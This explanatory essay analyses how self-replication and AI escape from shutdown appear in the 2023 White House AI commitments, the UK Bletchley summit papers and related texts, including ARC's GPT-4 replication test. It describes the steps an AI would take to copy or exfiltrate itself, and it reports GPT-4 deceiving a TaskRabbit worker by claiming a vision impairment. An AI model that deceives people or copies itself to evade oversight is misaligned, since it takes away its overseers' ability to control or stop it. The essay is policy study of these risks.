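# Self-replication in the 2023 White House AI commitments and the UK AI Safety Summit papers

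## The documents of 2023 and what they mean by self-replication

In writing about AI, self-replication means an AI system setting up a working copy of itself on another computer. Several governments put the idea into official documents in the second half of 2023. On 21 July, seven American AI companies promised the White House they would give self-replication "significant attention" when they tested new models for dangers. In October, the British government discussed it in papers for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Within a few days of the summit, it also appeared in a US executive order and in a code of conduct from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies.

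A newcomer will wonder why governments wrote about AI models copying themselves at all, and whether anyone had to do anything about it.

Self-replication is a worry because a company can withdraw a model from its own machines at any time, but it cannot withdraw copies running on machines it does not know about. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, accordingly placed self-replication under the ability to "evade shut down or human oversight" in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The main discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, stated that no current system had this capability, though researchers had found that AI systems could perform some of the relevant tasks. It also described the scenario of AI systems actively reducing human control as controversial among experts. The House of Lords Library records that in October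 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, named autonomous AI that evades human oversight as a potential future risk.

The documents imposed hardly any obligations. The companies' promises were voluntary, the British papers were not policy, and only the US executive order sought to require companies by law to report test results.

### What copying would take

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The UK government said the leading models of 2023 had hundreds of billions of weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 200 billion weights fills 400 gigabytes, which is too large to email unnoticed but manageable to send over a fast network connection.

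To copy itself, a model would have to get the file that holds its weights, which is the hardest step. Most commercial models run on the developer's servers, and customers send and receive text without access to the weights. The model normally has no access either, and would need a security flaw, a careless configuration or a person's help to get the file. Developers of open models, however, publish the weights for anyone to download, so a system built on one could fetch a copy of itself as easily as anyone else.

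A copy also needs hardware. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, held 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 400-gigabyte model in the example needs at least five of them to run. The Government Office for Science noted in the UK government's Annex A that even running an open model took more computing power than an average academic group had. A copy would therefore have to run on rented machines, which someone must pay for, or on hijacked ones, whose owner must not notice.

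Finally, something has to keep the copy running and let it act. A model by itself only answers requests. Developers turn it into an AI agent by adding software (a "scaffold") that prompts it to form a plan and gives it tools such as a web browser. The best-known agent of 2023 was AutoGPT. The UK government observed that agents that year often got stuck in loops or failed at crucial steps. If an agent moved its weights to a new server without the scaffold, the weights would sit idle. The agent would also have to restart the copy after a crash and keep paying for the server.

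Put this way, self-replication is a series of fairly ordinary computing steps, which testers can examine one at a time. *RepliBench*, a later set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute), covers them with 20 evaluations made up of 65 individual tasks. A model may pass many of these tasks and still be unable to complete the whole series. A developer's finding that a model cannot self-replicate therefore does not mean that the model can do none of the steps.

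### Viruses and thieves

Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. They are small programs that run on ordinary machines and follow copying instructions written by their programmers. A language model contains no such instructions. If it copied itself, it would do so by applying general skills, such as writing code, using a command line and opening an account, to a problem that nobody had solved for it in advance. The experts whom the UK government consulted for Annex A disagreed about whether abilities of this kind would appear only if people designed them or could emerge unintentionally.

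A computer virus spreads far more easily than an AI agent would, since it is tiny and needs no expensive chips. But a virus can only do what its author foresaw, whereas a capable agent could look for another way when blocked. That flexibility is the reason for treating the two separately, and in 2023 it was mostly hypothetical.

Searching the British papers for the word "replicating" can mislead. In the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, officials warned that criminals could use generative AI for "replicating malware", which means using AI as a tool to multiply malware. Annex B does not discuss models copying themselves.

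Copying by people is also a separate problem from self-replication. An employee may walk out with the weights, or a foreign intelligence service may steal them. In the UK government's discussion paper, a model being "exfiltrated" means theft by employees or outsiders. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the text of the July promises, covers the protection of unreleased weights in a separate commitment from the one on testing. Companies are to restrict access to staff whose job requires it and to watch for insider threats. Good security of this sort would also make it harder for a model to reach its own weights, but the commitment is meant to stop human thieves.

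The case in between is harder to classify, because a human intends the copying but the AI carries it out. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to copy itself onto a hundred rented servers. I can find no good reason to exclude this from self-replication. The American commitment seems to include it, since it concerns the "capacity" of models, and a model has the same capacity whoever asks it to copy itself. The UK government likewise accepted that a bad actor might give a system an objective of self-preservation.

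### Self-replication, self-exfiltration and ARA

Self-replication in the strict sense requires only a second running copy. An agent that starts another copy of its model on a spare server in the developer's own data centre has replicated, even though the developer can still switch both off. Self-exfiltration means that a system moves its own weights out of its developer's control. A model could do this without replicating, for example by uploading the file to a stranger's storage account where no one ever runs it. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is a much broader ability to acquire resources, create copies and adjust to new obstacles, all without human help. A system with ARA could keep operating after a cloud company closed its account. ARC Evals, the testing team that later became the independent organisation METR, examined GPT-4 for such abilities before its release in March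 2023.

The 2023 documents use these terms loosely. The White House text covers models that "make copies of themselves" but doesn't specify where the copies go or how long they last. In Annex A, the UK government mentions self-replication alongside a model's ability to move its own code between digital locations. That ability is close to self-exfiltration, though "code" is an odd word for weights. The discussion paper includes the full ARA idea of systems that could "autonomously persist, replicate, and adapt in cyberspace".

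The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of safety practices for AI companies, two days later. *Emerging processes* explains ARA as capabilities that could let a model "copy and run itself on other computer systems", which leaves out adaptation. A company could satisfy that explanation by testing only whether its model could launch a copy on a second machine, and most of the discussion paper's concern would remain untested.

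In the same passage, the UK government confused what a model can do with what it tends to do. It listed ARA under "controllability issues", which it defined as propensities to use capabilities in ways that neither users nor developers want, but it defined ARA itself as a set of capabilities. A model's ability to copy itself and its tendency to try need separate tests.

### The promises and the papers

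A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without a law requiring it. The companies said they intended to keep the July promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. They promised red-teaming, in which insiders or outsiders deliberately probe a system for harmful abilities and failures. A dangerous capability evaluation is narrower and tests whether a model can do a particular thing that could cause serious harm. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The White House text uses the term "transparency reports" for much the same thing, and the British papers mention "model cards".

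The UK government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced of the day, which included GPT-4. Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than those already released, and they name GPT-4 as one of the released models.

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House text does not list them, but Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) do. OpenAI also published the commitments in *Moving AI governance forward*, with the self-replication item intact. Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability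 AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. Some of the later signatories, such as Palantir, did not train the most powerful general-purpose models, so the promise to test such models may have had little practical effect on them.

The table lists the American commitments, the British papers and three later documents: Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October; the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI; and the Bletchley Declaration, which the countries at the summit agreed to.

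| Date in 2023 | Document | Issuer | Audience | Legal status | Self-replication in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Voluntary AI commitments | White House | AI companies that signed | Voluntary | Yes |
| 25 October | *Frontier AI* discussion paper | UK government | Summit participants | Not government policy | Yes, as autonomous replication |
| 25 October | Annex A, on future risks | UK government | Summit participants, policymakers | Not government policy | Yes |
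| 25 October | Annex B, on risks to 2025 | UK government | Summit participants | Risk assessment, no legal force | No, only malware |
| 27 October | *Emerging processes* | UK government | Leading AI companies and readers of their policies | Not policy that companies must enact | Yes, as ARA |
| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | US President | Federal agencies and, through them, companies | Binding on agencies until its repeal in January 2025 | Yes, along with "propagation" |
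| 30 October | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 | Developers of advanced AI | Voluntary | Yes, along with models that train other models |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | Countries at the summit and the EU | Governments and AI developers | Political declaration, not binding | No |

The UK government's website dates the discussion paper 25 October, but the government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, presents it as new on Thursday 26 October, the day of a speech by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Officials also prepared Annex C, the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, to inform the summit, but according to the publication page of the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), they added it to the set only on 28 April 2025, so the table omits it.

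Annex B and the Bletchley Declaration do not mention self-replication. Annex B looked about eighteen months ahead and covered only the risks considered key, so the omission is consistent with the discussion paper's view that no system at the time could self-replicate. It is not evidence that the risk was thought unreal. The Bletchley Declaration needed the agreement of countries as different as the United States and China, and its language on loss of control is general. Ministers told the UK Parliament that it placed a particularly strong responsibility on developers of frontier AI, but that is much less specific than asking a company to check whether its model can copy itself.

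## Where the wording came from

The self-replication clause probably goes back to a test that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, ran on GPT-4 before OpenAI released that model in March 2023. OpenAI published an account of the test. In May its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned self-replication to the US Senate, and in July the idea appeared in the White House commitments. The steps up to the Senate hearing are documented, but the link from OpenAI to the White House is inferred, and it is not known who wrote the clause.

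### The test on GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* explains why the company wanted such a test. Whatever goal a system pursues, it usually does better with more resources, and it fails if someone switches it off first. A capable enough system might therefore gather resources and resist shutdown even if nobody told it to. OpenAI called this "power-seeking" and gave ARC early access to GPT-4 to assess the risk. ARC examined one form of it, the ability to replicate autonomously and acquire resources.

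ARC gave GPT-4 a simple scaffold, a program that ran the code the model wrote and let the model reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program could make money, set up copies of itself and become more robust if it ran on a rented cloud server, with a little money to start with and an account with a language-model API (a service through which software sends text to a model on its developer's machines).

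Beth Barnes, who led the testing team, said in a June 2023 interview (Barnes, in *Crash Testing GPT-4*) that the program ran on one server and the model's weights were on another. On that description, a "copy" was a second program calling the same model through the API account, and OpenAI could have stopped both programs by closing the account. None of the tasks OpenAI listed required GPT-4 to obtain its own weights. The closest was setting up an open-source language model on a new server, which involves installing a model but not stealing its weights.

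ARC chose its tasks by thinking of the easiest way for an AI system to take over and picking out the hardest steps. Besides the server task, the tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, hiding traces on a server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. When GPT-4 failed, the testers considered whether a slightly better tool would have let it succeed, and if so they supplied the tool and tried again. They had no good way to connect the model to the web, so a person browsed on its instructions. Sometimes they had the model produce several options and chose the most promising, or they corrected a fact it had invented to see whether the attempt would otherwise have worked.

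In one famous episode, GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model, which the testers had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was one. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The exchange is a striking example of deception but only a small step towards replication, and a person was operating the browser for the model.

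Barnes recalled that GPT-4 could plan a phishing campaign in fair detail but carried out the steps in the wrong order, sending the email before building the website it linked to.

OpenAI reported that the versions ARC tested were "ineffective" at autonomous replication. In the introduction to the same document, it wrote more cautiously that the model was "probably not yet capable" of it.

The caution was justified because ARC tested several early versions of GPT-4 but never the one that OpenAI released. The released version could take in more text at once and was in some cases better at solving problems, and both improvements were relevant to why the earlier versions had failed. ARC also could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning can remove recurring mistakes or refusals that hide what a model can do. The corrections by hand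 were partly meant to make up for this, and failure even with such help is somewhat stronger evidence of inability. Still, OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge it.

In a footnote to the system card, OpenAI explained that "autonomously replicate" refers to self-replication, a concept it dated back at least to the Morris worm, a program that Robert Morris wrote in 1988 and that spread by copying itself. (The mathematician John von Neumann was already working on self-reproducing machines in the 1940s.) The footnote shows that OpenAI regarded ARC's test as a test of self-replication four months before the White House used the term.

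### Altman before the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use AI to kill everyone, on purpose or by accident. He asked each of them to name two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day.

Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable systems, a set of safety standards, and audits by independent experts. The standards would include tests that a model had to pass before release. One example he gave was testing whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He said OpenAI had used this example before.

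Altman almost certainly meant ARC's test. He did not name ARC in his answer, but OpenAI had published no other test of the kind. If so, he overstated what the test covered. ARC had looked at replication, but no task in the system card went as far as self-exfiltration. He was also turning an exploratory exercise into a condition for a licence, though ARC had set no pass mark and OpenAI had called the result preliminary.

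The phrase does not appear in Altman's written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), which mentions only that ARC had evaluated GPT-4's "ability to carry out certain autonomous actions". The word "exfiltration" does appear, in a passage on insider threats, where it refers to people stealing models and data. Dates in the text indicate that the statement was written before the hearing, although OpenAI's website gives 22 June as the submission date. The text refers to a White House meeting "earlier this month", which fits May, and the notes give 14 and 15 May as the dates on which OpenAI consulted its web sources. So self-replication was not in Altman's prepared statement, and he brought it up when a senator pressed him for specifics.

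Later in the same hearing, Altman did not mention self-replication when Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities should bring a model under the licensing regime. He first offered to follow up in writing. When Ossoff pressed him, he named the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents, then added, "Things like that". Self-replication was evidently not the first danger he thought of, though not much should be read into an improvised answer.

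Kennedy later asked in writing for a list of OpenAI's dangerous capability evaluations. Altman (2023) replied in *Questions for the Record*, enclosing the GPT-4 system card and pointing to the list of safety challenges on its fourth page. None of the list's twelve entries names replication, which OpenAI had placed under "potential for risky emergent behaviors". The test that Altman had described in May appears later in the card.

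Kennedy also asked which tests a model had to pass before release. Altman answered that OpenAI sometimes set targets, such as a percentage of outputs in a risk category that a model must refuse, and at other times relied on broader judgement. A safety board reviewed models likely to have much greater or more novel capabilities than earlier ones. He did not mention a required replication test. The standard he had recommended to the Senate was a proposal for future law, and his reply gives no sign that OpenAI already required models to meet it before release.

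### The research papers of those months

On 24 May, eight days after the hearing, Shevlane, Farquhar, Garfinkel and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper led by Google DeepMind on how developers should test for dangerous capabilities. They list "self-proliferation" among these capabilities. They used the term for a model's abilities to break out of the environment it runs in, earn money, buy cloud computing with that money, operate many other AI systems, and work out how to exfiltrate its own code and weights.

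The paper's description is closer to Altman's phrase than ARC's test was, because it includes escape as well as copying. The published version came out too late to be Altman's source. He could have seen the idea in a draft, since the co-authors included OpenAI staff, but there is no evidence that he did. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Paul Christiano of ARC were also co-authors. So by late May, people at three of the companies that would sign the July commitments had co-written a paper recommending tests for something very like self-replication.

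Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation* on 6 July, two weeks before the commitments. They discuss how governments could regulate models with dangerous capabilities, and describe industry self-regulation as an important first step that government intervention will need to follow. Of their main examples of dangerous capabilities, evading human control through deception is the closest to self-replication.

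*Frontier AI Regulation* also warns that capabilities may "proliferate", but it means that people may spread them, for instance by releasing a model openly or stealing it. In Shevlane and colleagues' "self-proliferation", the model does the spreading. The paper is good evidence that company staff were discussing mandatory testing just before the White House announcement, but it is a weak source for the clause's wording.

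ARC Evals' paper on autonomous replication appeared in August 2023, after the commitments, so the published version cannot have been a source for them.

### The wordings compared

The table shows how each text described the ability. The last three columns show whether the description covers a model making copies of itself, moving its own weights, and obtaining money or computing power.

| Date in 2023 | Source | Wording | Copies? | Own weights? | Resources? |
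|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI, GPT-4 system card | "autonomously replicate and acquire resources" | Yes | No | Yes |
| 16 May | Altman's spoken testimony | "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild" | Yes | Yes | No |
| May | Altman, written testimony | "certain autonomous actions" | No | No | No |
| 24 May | Shevlane and colleagues | "self-proliferation" | Implied | Yes | Yes |
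| June | Barnes, interview | "autonomously replicate itself" | Yes | No | Yes, as she explained it |
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues, main examples | Evading human control through deception | No | No | No |
| 21 July | White House commitments | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | Yes | No | No |

The White House used the narrowest description of copying in the table. It leaves out money, computing power and escape, as well as the word "autonomously", which was central to ARC's test.

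The drafters used the same verb as Altman, "self-replicate", and put it in quotation marks after a plain-English explanation. People do this with technical terms they have picked up from others, which suggests that the drafters took the word from specialists. We can't tell which specialists from the word alone, because it is an old and obvious term for the idea.

The list containing the clause is a better clue. The White House asked companies to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the effects of system interaction and tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. OpenAI had covered all of these in the GPT-4 system card. Its section on ARC's test comes directly between the one on cybersecurity and one called "Interactions with other systems", in which testers gave GPT-4 tools for finding and buying chemicals. On cyber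 risk, both texts mention discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

I doubt that two groups working separately would put self-replication next to tool use by chance. The overlap makes the system card, or someone who knew it well, a plausible source, but does not prove the connection. OpenAI's list also includes hallucinations, privacy, economic impacts and overreliance, which are missing from the White House's list of testing priorities. Weapons, cyberattacks and bias were standard subjects by the summer of 2023, and both documents could have drawn on the same conversations.

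### From the White House meeting to the commitments

On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. It is not known whether anyone there raised self-replication.

Work on a joint announcement seems to have begun soon afterwards, if not before. In his written testimony, Altman looked forward to working with the administration "to announce meaningful steps" against AI risks. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, encouraged the same approach, telling the witnesses that the industry did not have to wait for Congress.

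By 22 June, Altman had written to the senators that he saw a role for companies to make "voluntary commitments" on testing before release, content provenance (ways of showing where a piece of content came from), and trust and safety. The White House announced commitments on testing and provenance a month later. Altman's letter is good evidence that OpenAI favoured the form the July commitments took and knew in general what they might cover, but it does not mention a self-replication clause.

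These documents do not show who wrote the clause. The White House text lists no drafters, and Altman described no negotiations in his testimony or written answers. The authorship should be treated as unknown until a participant gives an account or early drafts come to light.

OpenAI is the best guess for the company that suggested the clause, given Altman's testimony and the resemblance between the two lists. Anthropic is a serious alternative, because ARC had worked with its model Claude as well as with GPT-4, and one of Anthropic's founders had co-written the paper on extreme risks. Google DeepMind had led that paper, and Altman told the Senate that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were all working on evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Officials could also have thought of the clause without a company's suggestion, since the system card was public and the Senate hearing had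 been in the news.

The surviving texts are consistent with either a company proposing the clause or officials insisting on it. The difference affects how to read the promise, because a company that proposed the clause may have been offering to do something it already knew how to do, whereas the companies made a concession if officials insisted on it.

### The "science fiction" objection

The first public criticism came on the day of the Senate hearing, two months before the commitments. The Associated Press described Altman's remark as hinting at "futuristic concerns" about AI systems that could manipulate people into giving up control, although his sentence had been about copying and escape. The report also quoted a former Biden administration official who had helped write the administration's plan for an AI bill of rights. In The Christian Science Monitor's version, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*,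 the official called super-powerful AI a far-off "science fiction trope". The official argued that concentrating on it could make it harder to act on existing harms, which required regulators to look closely at data transparency, discrimination, trickery and disinformation.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* included the words about futuristic concerns but left out the official's critical response.

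The objection is that AI of this kind was far off, and that regulators would use up their limited time and staff on remote dangers. OpenAI partly agreed with the first claim, having called autonomous replication "speculative" in the system card.

Barnes addressed the technological claim in her June interview, though not in reply to the official. She said that models at the time could already perform many of the basic components of making money, getting resources and copying themselves to a server, and that "this isn't a distant sci-fi scenario". Her own team's results weaken this argument, because GPT-4 could do some of the steps but failed at the whole task.

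Barnes had a better argument for testing early. Most technologies do limited damage when they go wrong because a person has to decide each time to use them. An AI system that can keep itself running without anyone's help lacks that limit, so a developer who waits for the ability to appear before testing for it may find out too late. Barnes wanted companies to test before training a much larger model as well as before releasing one, because use inside the company or by early customers could be almost as risky as general release. She also wanted models to grow in fairly small steps, with a check at each, so that no company would increase its training computation a hundredfold at once.

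Barnes set the threshold low. A model more capable than GPT-4 would meet it if the model could plausibly replicate by itself "assuming no human resistance". Her team did not consider when people would notice the copies and shut them down, so a model could meet the threshold and still be easy to stop. A low threshold is sensible for an early warning, but it makes "can self-replicate" in ARC's sense a weaker claim than it sounds. A critic could fairly complain if politicians took it to mean that a model was about to escape.

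Agents also worried people outside the AI companies and their testers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising the industry's claims, told the Senate hearing that Auto-GPT frightened him because of the risks to cybersecurity. He wanted an outside agency to seek reassurance about such products before their release.

None of this settles the political claim, though the hearing offers little support for it. The dangers Senator Josh Hawley listed there were job losses, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections. Near the end, Altman said that most of the discussion had been about current risks and that this was appropriate. But one hearing is a poor measure of what regulators do over several years, and Senator Chris Coons pointed out at the same session that existing agencies were short of resources and legal powers. The official's concern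 would apply more to a new licensing agency, which needs public money and staff, than to the promise the companies made in July, which left the testing to them and listed bias and discrimination alongside self-replication.

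## What the White House clause promises, phrase by phrase

The self-replication clause is a single line in the first of the eight White House commitments. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" and agreed to give five subjects "significant attention" when designing that red-teaming. Self-replication is the fourth, between tool use and societal risks.

A reader could easily miss the mention of self-replication. The preamble to the July document lists only biological, cybersecurity and societal risks for companies to assess. The heading of the first commitment adds misuse and national security, but not self-replication. The fact sheet issued the same day, which appears in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists biosecurity, cybersecurity and "broader societal effects". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures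 Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) repeats that list for the second group of signatories.

Both fact sheets present these risks as examples, so leaving out self-replication does not narrow the promise, and officials left out tool use too. The omission probably affected who heard about the clause. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, commented on the July fact sheet passage by passage in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) and never mentioned self-replication. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm WilmerHale, summarises all eight commitments and does not mention it either. Anyone relying on these summaries would not have known to ask a company about self-replication.

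### What the companies agreed to do

The companies committed to developing a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope" and to giving the five subjects significant attention "in designing the regime". Taken literally, the second phrase requires that attention while the companies are planning their tests. A company would arguably keep its word if its safety team studied self-replication for a month, concluded that its models were nowhere near capable of it, and left it out of the testing programme.

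Most people would expect a company that gives a subject significant attention when designing its tests to then test for it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) took this stricter view in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored the 16 signatories on their public record. A company earned the point for covering the listed risks only if it had published evidence of red-teaming on all of them. Theirs is the more natural reading, though the drafters could have removed the doubt by writing that companies "will test for" the five subjects.

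The clause doesn't define how much attention is "significant". Wang and colleagues complained that none of the eight commitments has conditions for satisfactory conduct, and asked how much red-teaming the White House wanted. The vagueness had practical effects. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a Meta spokesperson said a year after the announcement that the company did not specifically test for self-replication but did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. This is a weak defence, because cyber capabilities are already the second item on the list, and the fourth item, self-replication, would add nothing if testing for them were enough.

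The item is "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves". It refers to "models", whereas the items on weapons and cyberattacks refer to what "systems" can do. A model without a scaffold cannot copy itself, and a company could truthfully report this without running a test. The item makes sense only if the company tests the model with tools. So an auditor should ask which tools the testers supplied, and whether they improved them after a failure, as ARC did with GPT-4.

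The weapons and cyber items also come with examples of what to look for, such as lower barriers to acquiring a weapon, but the self-replication item has none. Two companies could therefore both claim to have tested for self-replication, even if one gave its model the weights and checked whether it could start a second copy, while the other required its model to obtain the weights and pay for the server.

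Companies must draw on "independent domain experts" for the testing regime as a whole, so a company could hire outside biologists for the weapons tests and have only its own staff test for self-replication.

The body of the first commitment does not specify that testing must come before release, but this was clearly the intention. The preamble and the fact sheet both describe testing before release, and the companies agreed elsewhere to report on tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". It is less clear which version of a model they must test. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that outside experts might examine the model immediately before deployment or only an earlier version that could still change, as ARC did with GPT-4. The companies also set no date for having the testing regime in place. The White House wrote that they were making the commitments "immediately", but this refers only to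 when they made the promise.

The company has set no pass mark for the tests, and it has not promised to delay the release, add safeguards or test again if they show that a model can copy itself. Ee and O’Brien noted that the company does not even have to brief senior staff on the results before those staff decide whether to release the model.

In the second commitment, which comes closest to setting out a next step, the companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous or emergent capabilities with each other and with governments. Their firmest promise was to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards, which "can facilitate" such sharing. A company that joined the forum but did not share its result would not clearly have broken the commitment.

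Under the July document, the company decides how much replication is too much. The White House wrote in the preamble that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them, but that duty does not set a limit on replication. A model that can copy itself is not necessarily unsafe, since one that meets Barnes's threshold may still be easy to stop.

The drafters had good reason not to set a pass mark. They called safety evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry", and in July 2023 there was no agreed test for self-replication. But they could still have set out a procedure, because a company does not need settled science to promise that a named executive will review the result or that it will tell the government about a positive one. Wang and colleagues suggested putting such details in an appendix, which would have kept the main document readable. Tim Fist of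 CNAS welcomed the commitments but wanted companies to have a way to prove that they had met them, since a company can meet a commitment on paper without doing enough to reduce the risk.

### Which models count

The promise covers only models "within scope", which the July scope rule defines as generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The rule gives an example in brackets: models more powerful than any released at the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

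The rule covers only models stronger than every released model, so the strongest released model sets the threshold. Fist considered that model to be GPT-4. If Amazon had released a language model far better than Titan but slightly worse than GPT-4, the rule would not have required the company to give any attention to self-replication.

The main difficulty is the word "current", which could refer to 21 July 2023 or to the day of each new release. On the first reading, every later model that surpasses GPT-4 is in scope. On the second, a model is in scope only if it surpasses everything on the market when it is released.

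The bracketed list favours a fixed baseline. It refers to "currently released models" in a document with a known date, and if the baseline moved, the names would be of little use once newer models had overtaken them. Fist seems to have read the rule this way, since he wrote that it excluded systems no more capable than "today's best". Other points favour a moving baseline. A frontier moves by nature, and the names follow "e.g.", so they are examples. The companies also meant the promises to last until regulation replaced them, and over several years a fixed baseline would cover more and more ordinary models as cheap ones overtook GPT-4. Davis Wright Tremaine told clients that the commitments would apply only to "the next generation" of models, which fits either reading.

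Because the baseline moves, the duty to test may not cover a model that can copy itself. Suppose one company releases such a model, and a week later a competitor releases another that is just as capable. The competitor has no duty to test its model because that model is not more powerful than the frontier, even though its rank in the market doesn't affect whether it can copy itself.

The fixed baseline is the better reading for this reason, and the extra work it requires is tolerable. A company would have to consider self-replication for many modest models, but only for "major" releases, and a short check might count as "significant attention" for a model that cannot reliably install software. Still, the wording does not rule out the other reading, and a company that relied on that reading would have a respectable argument.

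Under either reading, it is unclear how to compare two models. "Overall more powerful" might refer to average scores on standard tests, the computing power used in training, or the developer's opinion. The word "overall" fits self-replication poorly, because self-replication depends on specific skills such as writing code and managing servers. A model built for those skills could be the best in the world at them but fall short of GPT-4 in general, in which case the rule would not cover it. Fist thought that the commitments probably did not apply to narrow systems, and added that it would be nearly impossible to get promises from everyone able to build them.

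The rule also covers models for which the clause is unnecessary. It has a separate comparison for image generators, so one that surpassed DALL-E 2 could be in scope. Read literally, the clause would then require the developer to give significant attention to whether the image generator can copy itself.

### The texts of September 2023 and July 2024

The eight companies that joined in September 2023 signed a different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The self-replication item has the same wording, but the baseline is "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", so each company measures a new model against its own best model.

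The September rule made the promise more meaningful for companies behind the leaders, because it covers a company's next improvement on its own best model, however far behind OpenAI the company is. Under the July rule, such a company could have signed and then released models for years without any of them being covered.

In the same revision, however, the White House weakened the duty itself. The new signatories have to consider the five subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This condition is sensible for an image generator but partly circular for a language model, because a company has to test the model's capabilities to find out whether self-replication is relevant to them. A simple preliminary test would solve this, since the company could reasonably stop if the model cannot set up a program on a rented server. The words "use case" are harder to defend,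 because hardly any customer buys a model so that it can copy itself, and a company could almost always cite the intended use to dismiss the subject.

The word "produced" creates another weakness in the September rule. The July rule compared new models with released ones, but the September rule compares them with the best model the company has produced. Suppose a company trains a very powerful model, keeps it for its own staff, and sells the public a reduced version that is still better than any competitor's product. On a literal reading, the reduced version is out of scope because it is not more powerful than the model the company kept, though probably no one intended this.

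"Current" is also ambiguous, since it may mean the company's best model in September 2023 or its best at the time of each new release.

It is also unclear whether the new rule applied to the seven original companies. Wang and colleagues say the White House modified the scope, and they scored every signatory on its flagship model, though they accept that other models might also be in scope. But the White House announced a "second round" of commitments from eight companies, and neither the announcement nor the new text withdraws the July version. Without evidence that the first seven agreed to the change, it is fairest to hold each company to the text it signed.

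That principle doesn't settle which version of the commitments applies to Apple. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) states only that Apple "has signed onto the voluntary commitments". It contains no new text or baseline and does not identify the version Apple signed. The version could make a large difference, because under the July text the clause would apply to Apple's models only once they surpassed the best in the whole industry.

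### Four invented releases

Four hypothetical models illustrate what the rules mean in practice. All are finished a few years after the promises, when the leading models are well ahead of GPT-4. The first is a new flagship, the most capable model on the market. The second is a smaller, cheaper model from the same company, better than GPT-4 but weaker than the flagship. The third is an open-weight model from another company, also better than GPT-4 but behind the leaders. The fourth is more powerful than the other three, but its developer uses it only internally.

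The table shows whether the clause applies to each. The last column assumes that a company compares a new model with its best model at the time.

| Model | July text, fixed baseline | July text, moving baseline | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flagship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller, cheaper model | Yes | No | No |
| Open-weight model behind the leaders | Yes | No | Only if it beats the company's previous best |
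| Powerful model used only internally | No | No | No |

The company's flagship is clearly in scope only because it is the most powerful model on the market. The July baseline moves as new models are released, so if a competitor had released a stronger model the month before, the flagship would be out of scope, even though it would still be the company's most important product.

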